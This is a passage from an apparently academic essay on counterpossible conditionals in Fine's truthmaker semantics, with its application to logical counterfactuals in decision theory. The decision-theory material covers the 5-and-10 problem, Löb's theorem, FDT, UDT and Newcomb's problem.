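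1. If the match had gone unstruck or a bell had rung, and someone had struck the match, a bell would have rung.
2. By the reduction, if the match had gone unstruck or a bell had rung, then if someone had struck the match, a bell would have rung.
3. The match did go unstruck, so the antecedent of step 2 is true. By modus ponens, if someone had struck the match, a bell would have rung.

We could replace the bell with anything, so this would be a disaster. Impossible states can let us reject step 1, because it has the same form as the counterfactual about Ann and Bob. One verifier of its antecedent is the fusion of the match's being struck and its going unstruck, and if that fusion has an outcome without a bell, step 1 is false. But the repair that rescued the counterfactual about Bob would make step 1 true again, and the argument would succeed.

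Another option is to reject modus ponens for nested conditionals, as Vann McGee proposed in 1985. Walters gives McGee's example from the 1980 US presidential election. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, led the polls ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson a distant third. It seemed true that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. A Republican was going to win. But it seemed false that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, since Carter was the runner-up. Walters finds McGee's conclusion hard to accept. Someone who wants Fine's reduction must therefore give up either a rule or a counterfactual about Bob, both of which are very plausible.

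Williamson raised a different objection in the debate. His example was the claim, about the meeting itself, that if nobody had organised it, then if somebody had, it would have gone much as it actually went. The reduction turns this into a counterfactual about a meeting that was both organised and not organised. Williamson said the result is trivial, whereas the original is a substantive claim that might well be false. On his view, people can make one supposition and then evaluate a second from within it, without assuming that the two hold together.

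The charge of triviality assumes vacuism, which someone who admits impossible states can deny. But this doesn't fully answer Williamson. Suppose the meeting would have gone unorganised only if the speakers had quarrelled. If it had been organised in those circumstances, it might have been bad-tempered, which is why the original sentence is false. A counterfactual about a meeting both organised and not organised might also be false, but for a different reason.

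Fine accepted that English has the reading Williamson described. He said that he was concerned with a regimented language designed for particular purposes, and that it was not clear that giving up this reading would be a loss. When a student asked about "if P, then if not P, Q", he confirmed that it reduces to a counterfactual with the antecedent "P and not P". He compared this to propositional logic, where it is useful to know that every formula is equivalent to one in a standard form, even though nobody wants to write only in that form. The comparison makes the reduction look slightly better than it is, because putting a formula into standard form preserves its meaning, while the reduction loses one ordinary meaning of the English sentence.

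### What the states could be

Williamson also doubted that the idea of truthmaking extends much beyond its best examples. We learn something when we hear that a disjunct makes a disjunction true, or that a particular pen makes it true that there is a pen on the table. But it is hard to say what makes it true that it is not snowing, or that there are no dragons, without repeating the sentence. Both kinds of sentence matter for counterpossibles, because the contradiction about rain needs a state of its *not* raining, and "p is the largest prime" is a universal claim, that no number above p is prime.

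Fine replied that his theory is a semantics and not a metaphysics, so he can accept negative facts without deciding whether they belong to the world. To account for there being no dragons, he suggested combining each thing's not being a dragon with the fact that these are all the things there are. Williamson, following Bertrand Russell, answered that this last fact is itself negative, and so is the kind of fact that needed explaining. Fine then pointed out that the extra fact is not needed if it is necessary which things exist. This reply works better for numbers than for dragons, because many philosophers think that dragons could have existed but that the numbers could not have been different.

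Plebani, Rosella and Saitta (2022), in *Truthmakers, Incompatibility, and Modality*, give a more systematic account of the negative cases by taking incompatibility between states as basic. A ball's being red is exactly incompatible with its being blue, but its being red and oval is only inexactly incompatible with its being blue and oval, because only the colors conflict. A state falsifies a simple sentence if it is exactly incompatible with all of the sentence's verifiers. An impossible state is one incompatible with itself, usually because two of its parts conflict, as being round conflicts with being square.

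This improves on a theory that simply lists which states are possible. As defined, such a list could count the fusion of a sentence's verifier and falsifier as possible, whereas Plebani and colleagues can prove that the two always conflict. They also suggest how an impossible state without obvious parts might still be a combination. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, so Hesperus could not have been different from Phosphorus. The state of its being different could consist of the object Hesperus and a property that conflicts with it. Whales and the property of being a fish would be a similar case. Plebani and colleagues concede that explaining how an object and a property fuse is not trivial, and they leave open whether some impossible states have no conflicting parts.

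Silva asks what sort of thing a state is. If states were concrete pieces of reality, an impossible state would be a concrete thing that *realised* an impossibility, which is much harder to accept than a book that merely describes one. Making only the impossible states abstract would leave it unclear why the possible ones should be any different. Silva prefers to build all states as pairs of sets, one for what the state makes true and the other for what it makes false. The members of these sets are structured combinations of ordinary objects and properties, such as a bag and the colour brown, and the bag need not actually be brown. A contradictory state is then easy to construct by putting the same combination into both sets.

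Many other constructions would work equally well, just as there are many ways to identify the numbers with sets. Silva accepts this and holds that we stipulate which objects play the role of states. On this account, impossible states are just as mysterious as impossible worlds, which supports Berto against Fine.

### What fixes their outcomes

None of these accounts determines what would result from an impossible state. Suppose that rain conflicts only with the absence of rain. The impossible state of rain and no rain is then compatible with snow and also with the absence of snow, so facts about incompatibility do not settle whether it would be snowing. Silva's sets record what a state makes true and false, not what would happen if it obtained.

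In Fine's semantics, outcomes can follow from conceptual connections as well as causal ones. Impossible antecedents require a notion of outcome at least this broad, because the laws of nature do not predict what follows from a contradiction. Brast-McKie's comparison of possible worlds explains ordinary outcomes more fully. But no possible world contains an impossible state, so this comparison cannot supply the outcomes needed to make a counterpossible false.

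Another approach replaces the outcome relation with a function that takes an antecedent and a world and selects the relevant states, as Stalnaker's theory selects a world. The selection could then depend on the antecedent, which would also help with the 100 feet of snow. For "it is raining and not raining", the function could select a state without snow, and for Hobbes's success, a state in which the children are indifferent. But it could just as easily select a blizzard or a crowd of anxious children unless a further principle rules these out. For ordinary antecedents, causal knowledge and similarity to the actual world rule out many unsuitable states. For impossible ones, the theorist has to say which facts to keep and which inferences to follow, and the answer may be different for a proof about primes than for Hobbes.

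## Choosing between $5 and $10: logical counterfactuals in decision theory

A program that chooses between actions has to compare what would happen if it took each one. If the program is deterministic, its output is a mathematical fact, so every output but one is impossible. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a fixed program had a different output. Anyone building such a program therefore needs some counterpossibles to be false and the program to be able to find out which ones.

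Fine has linked his semantics to artificial intelligence, though not to this problem. In his debate with Williamson, he said that one of his principal motivations was the frame problem, the problem of representing everything an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. He did not know whether anyone had pursued that direction. Nobody seems to have published an application of his semantics to logical counterfactuals, but it is easy to try one on a small case.

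### A proof that makes itself true

An agent outputs either 5 or 10 and receives that many dollars. It has its own code and the code of the environment that pays it, and it reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe programs and proofs. The agent goes through a list of payoff pairs (x, y) and checks for each whether Peano arithmetic proves "if I output 5, I get x, and if I output 10, I get y". It stops at the first pair for which there is a proof and takes the action with the higher payoff in that pair. For simplicity, we assume the agent can always tell whether a proof exists, which no real program can do.

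The pair 5 and 10 is provable, and an agent that reached it would output 10. But suppose the pair 5 and 0 comes first on the list. Let S be the sentence "if I output 5, I get 5, and if I output 10, I get 0", where "if" is the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false.

1. Suppose that S is provable. The agent checks S first, finds that 5 beats 0, and outputs 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because its antecedent, "I output 10", is false.
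3. So if S is provable, S is true. This reasoning uses only the two programs' code, so arithmetic can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves S.
5. The agent therefore outputs 5.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, concerns theories like Peano arithmetic. If such a theory proves "if S is provable, then S", it proves S. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. Then the theory proves "if L is provable, then S". It also proves that L is provable, since it can check the proof of L, so it proves S. Therefore, if L is provable, S is provable too. By assumption, if S is provable, then S, so if L is provable, then S. That is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. Since L is provable, S follows.

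The agent's reasoning contains no false step. S is true because the agent doesn't output 10. But a material conditional with a false antecedent gives the agent no information about what would have happened if it had taken the other action.

The failure also depends on the order of the list. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to one of them. This agent would output 10. Arithmetic proves "if I output 10, I get 10", and the agent could go wrong only by first finding a proof of "if I output 5, I get 10". Arithmetic could prove that only if it also proved that the agent does not output 5. But finding the proof would make the agent output 5, so arithmetic would be inconsistent.

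LessWrong's *5-and-10* informally describes the reasoning that this argument excludes. An agent concludes that it will never choose $5, infers that choosing $5 implies any payoff at all, and so chooses $5. A consistent agent of the kind just described can't prove the first step about itself, but it can prove such things about other programs. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a program can choose High, Med or Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its code always outputs Low. It is provable in arithmetic that the program does not output Med, and therefore that if it outputs Med, it gets 3. If the search considers Med before High, it returns Med as the program's best action. A good search order keeps the agent from misjudging its own options, but the conditional is still the wrong one for evaluating actions.

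### Replacing the conditional

Let S* be S with both material conditionals replaced by Fine's counterfactual. If S* is provable, the agent still outputs 5. But step 2 fails, because "if the agent output 10, it would get 0" no longer follows from the fact that the agent doesn't output 10. Without step 2, arithmetic has no proof of "if S* is provable, then S*", so Löb's theorem does not apply.

Giving up Substitution does not block the argument. A vacuist accepts step 2, because a program that outputs 5 cannot output 10. An agent whose axioms included vacuism and the necessity of arithmetic could prove "if S* is provable, then S*" and would output 5 again. Fine's 2012 theory has the same weakness, so the second half of S* can be false only if we add an impossible state of the program outputting 10 and give it an outcome without a payoff of 0.

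Blocking the bad proof does not yet let the agent prove the right answer. The material conditional "if I output 10, I get 10" followed directly from the environment's code, but the corresponding counterfactual does not. The code describes what the environment actually does, so the agent needs a further axiom stating that the environment would work the same way if the output were different.

### Three outcomes

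Suppose that the program actually outputs 5 in world w, and let t be the impossible state of its outputting 10. There are at least three candidates for the outcome of imposing t on w:

- **Payoff 10.** The program outputs 10 instead of 5, the environment pays 10, and everything else is as it is in w.
- **Payoff 0.** The program outputs 10 instead of 5, but the environment pays nothing.
- **Contradictory.** This is the fusion t ⊔ w. The program outputs both 5 and 10, and the environment pays 5, as it actually does.

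Güngör's (2017) *Exact Semantics for Indicative Conditionals* sets out four constraints that Fine places on outcomes. Inclusion requires an outcome to contain the imposed state, and all three candidates contain t. Actuality requires any state that is part of w to have an outcome that is also part of w. This doesn't concern t, and we can satisfy it by letting w be the outcome of each of its parts. Incorporation, which Fine uses in his reply to Bacon's half-pipe, requires that if u is an outcome of t, it is also an outcome of t together with any part of u. We can satisfy this by making each candidate an outcome of every part of itself that contains t.

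The remaining constraint, Maximality, requires every outcome to be a complete possible world. This excludes all three candidates, so every counterfactual about outputting 10 would be vacuously true, as happened with rain and no rain when we allowed only possible outcomes. According to Güngör, Fine uses Maximality to ensure that whatever follows classically from a true consequent is also a true consequent. We can keep Maximality for possible antecedents and drop it for impossible ones, where we don't want this kind of closure.

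The remaining constraints do not distinguish the candidates. If the only outcome is the one with a payoff of 10, "if the program output 10, the payoff would be 10" is true, as it should be. If the only outcome is the one with a payoff of 0, the agent's mistaken belief that the payoff would be 0 comes out true. If all three are outcomes, it is false that the payoff would be 10, and the corresponding claims for 0 and 5 are also false. Fine's semantics can therefore express the right answer, but selecting it requires something outside the semantics.

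We could naturally also require the environment's payment rule to hold in every outcome. If we write the rule as a material conditional, "either the program does not output 10 or the payoff is 10", it excludes the outcome with a payoff of 0 but not the contradictory outcome. In the contradictory outcome, the program still outputs 5, which verifies "the program does not output 10" and therefore the rule, even though the payoff is 5. So we also have to require that the old output disappear when we impose the new one. Together, the two requirements leave only the payoff of 10.

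It is harder to explain why an agent that doesn't already know the answer should accept these requirements. The program's code does not produce 10, so it conflicts with an output of 10 just as the actual output does. If we removed everything that conflicts with t, we would remove the code too, and would be imagining a different program. If we keep the code, some step of the calculation has to come out differently, and it matters which step. In LessWrong's other version of the problem, an agent supposes it chooses $5, remembers that it always chooses more money, and concludes that $5 must be more than $10. The agent keeps the fact that it maximises money and gives up a fact about numbers. Its conclusion is absurd, but none of Fine's constraints rules it out.

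There are many ways for a program to output 10, such as an error in comparing two numbers or in the last line. Fine's condition requires all of them to lead to a payoff of 10, so the objection that *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?* raises about 100 feet of snow applies here too.

### Newcomb's problem

Everyone agrees that you should take the $10 rather than the $5, but in Newcomb's problem, the right choice depends on how we understand the counterfactuals. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or just the opaque one. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box.

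Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what would happen if you performed it. Since the contents of the boxes are already settled, taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever they are. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, evaluates an action by what would happen if your decision *algorithm* had that action as its output. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, gives a formula which in simplified notation is

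FDT(a) = Σₛ P(s ‖ the algorithm outputs a) × V(a, s).

Here P(s ‖ A) is the probability of s on the counterfactual supposition that A, and V(a, s) is the value of doing a when s is true. If the predictor is right 90% of the time whatever the algorithm outputs, taking one box has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. FDT therefore recommends taking one box.

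These sums are right only if the prediction changes with the algorithm's output. Not everything correlated with the choice should change, though. In a case Kocurek discusses, a brain lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. FDT permits smoking, since a different output would not have removed the lesion. FDT also recommends taking one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and you can see the million, because if the algorithm had output "take both", the million would probably not have been there. To support both recommendations, outcomes have to give up a fact that the agent can see in the
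 transparent case but keep a fact that the agent may not know in the smoking case. Many philosophers would reject the recommendation about the transparent boxes, but an advocate of FDT needs a theory of outcomes that yields it.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of theories that choose a policy by its value as judged before any observation, also needs logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein credit Wei Dai and Yudkowsky with independently discovering the idea of varying an algorithm's logical output instead of one machine's physical output. The proof-searching agent described above is their attempt to make the idea precise. In their main example, two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because, if the other program cooperates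 with probability p independently of what this one does, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has one of 2p + 1.

The proof-searching agent first looks for an action that guarantees a payoff of 3, but finds none because the two programs always act alike. It then proves that it gets 2 if it cooperates, so it cooperates. The agent doesn't need to be told where its copy is, because any proof about the environment already covers the copy.

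This works less well when the environment involves chance, since there may be no proof that an action leads to any particular outcome. The agent would instead need the expected payoff given that it outputs *a*. But if it does not output *a*, a reasoner that knows all of arithmetic gives that condition a probability of zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability divides by zero. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that UDT probably needs a better account of counterpossibles.

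### Whose algorithm?

Kocurek argues that FDT needs counterpossibles less often than its advocates think. "The agent's algorithm" can name a particular mathematical function, which could not have had a different output. It can also mean whatever algorithm the agent has, just as "the president" can mean whoever holds the office. On this second reading, "the agent's algorithm outputs one-boxing" is a contingent claim, because the agent could have had a different algorithm. FDT makes the same recommendations in Newcomb's problem and the smoking case on either reading. The second reading also suits people better, since hardly anyone knows which function describes their decisions.

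Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, makes a similar suggestion in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Schwarz asks why the agent should not simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain action.

Kocurek makes an exception for an agent who is certain that it would still have its actual algorithm even if the output were different. For such an agent, the two readings coincide and the antecedent is impossible again. Programs that can read their own source code are the most likely examples, and FDT's advocates designed the theory with artificial agents in mind.

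But an agent that can read its own code faces the problem only if it also has a reason to hold that code fixed. I can know that I live in Paris and still suppose that I live in Rome, and a program that knows its code could likewise suppose that it has different code. A copy of the agent provides a reason to hold the code fixed. If a distant twin has been running the same code independently, changing the agent's code may leave the twin's unchanged, and the reason for cooperating disappears. By contrast, the contingent reading works when a predictor has examined the agent's code, because the predictor would have examined different code had the agent been different.

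For the cases that remain, Kocurek describes three families of existing accounts:

- Similarity accounts add impossible worlds to the Lewis–Stalnaker theory, as Nolan does.
- Grounding accounts extend causal models, which represent what depends on what, to include mathematical facts.
- Counterconventional accounts treat an impossible supposition as a shift in what the words mean, so that no impossible worlds are needed.

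Kocurek, who favours the third approach, thinks the problem is solvable but that the best solution is still an open question. Fine's semantics is not among the approaches listed.

### From true and false to expected value

Schwarz doubts that an agent can suppose something impossible and still have coherent probabilities. An agent that supposes its algorithm has a different output should presumably remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic, but these axioms logically imply that the algorithm does not have that output. The agent would then be certain of both the axioms and something they refute, which violates the laws of probability. Kocurek gives the example of an agent that supposes "A and not-A" and so gives probability 1 to both A and not-A, although the two probabilities should add up to 1.

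Kocurek replies that "not" has two meanings here. The agent's "not" can depart from classical logic under a strange supposition, while the theorist's "not" stays classical. The agent's sentence "not-A" may be true in a situation where A is also true, but A can't be both true and not true in that situation, in the theorist's sense of "not". The laws of probability apply to the theorist's "not".

This reply suits Fine's semantics well. We can assign probabilities to outcomes, and every outcome either verifies a given sentence or fails to verify it, even if it also verifies the sentence's negation. The contradictory outcome above verifies both "the program outputs 10" and "the program does not output 10". The probabilities remain coherent as long as we don't assume that the outcomes verifying "does not output 10" are exactly those that fail to verify "outputs 10".

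Fine's truth condition does not supply these probabilities. A simple way to use it in Kocurek's formula would be to let P(s ‖ A) be the probability that the counterfactual A > s is true. But suppose all three outcomes of outputting 10 are allowed and the agent is certain of everything in the model. Then "the payoff would be 10", "the payoff would be 0" and "the payoff would be 5" are all false, so each has probability 0. The expected value of outputting 10 is therefore 0, and the agent takes the $5.

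To avoid this, the theory needs a weight for each way in which the program could output 10, and a weight for each outcome of each way. The expected value is then the weighted average of the payoffs. This would also handle bizarre ways for an antecedent to be true, such as 100 feet of snow, by giving them very little weight. But the theory would need a way to choose the weights. If the three outcomes in the model get equal weight, the average payoff for outputting 10 is (10 + 0 + 5)/3 = 5, and the agent is indifferent between $5 and $10. It is also unclear what value to average if an impossible outcome contains two different payoffs.

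Kocurek suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which orderings or dependencies bring the best results. That may work in practice, but an agent trained this way would rely on what happened when programs actually had different outputs, which is not the same as knowing what would follow if its own output were different.

### Does the predictor's program change too?

Suppose the predictor's program is written in a different language from the agent's but always gives the same output. FDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem requires the predictor's output to change with the agent's. Proof-based UDT gets this result whenever the programs' agreement is provable in arithmetic, because "I take one box" then implies "the predictor's program outputs one box". In Fine's semantics, the two programs' outputs can be different states, and an outcome of changing one need not include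 a change in the other. The distinctions between states that block the bad proof about $5 and $10 therefore also allow the predictor's output to stay the same when the agent's changes.

Requiring outcomes to respect every equivalence that arithmetic can prove is much too strong. If the agent's program actually outputs 5, arithmetic refutes both "the program outputs 10" and "0 = 1", and therefore proves that they are equivalent. Every outcome of the program's outputting 10 would then make "0 = 1" true, along with every other arithmetical falsehood. A better requirement would count only proofs that show the two programs agree on every input without working out what either of them outputs. It is not obvious how to distinguish these proofs from the rest. This requirement also wouldn't cover a predictor whose program is only a rough model of the agent, agreeing with the agent's program most of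 the time and never referring to its code. Soares and Fallenstein leave open how a change in one program should affect another that is related to it only in this way.

The same difficulty arises for a single algorithm facing different problems. Schwarz asks whether we can suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem while holding fixed its answers to the others. If not, FDT may recommend an action because of the benefits of a different action in another problem. Even with one problem, the results can be strange. Schwarz imagines someone who would be miserable as a parent but is very glad to exist, and whose father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, this person would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having a child. The argument depends on supposing that the father's decision, made decades earlier, would differ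 if his child's did.
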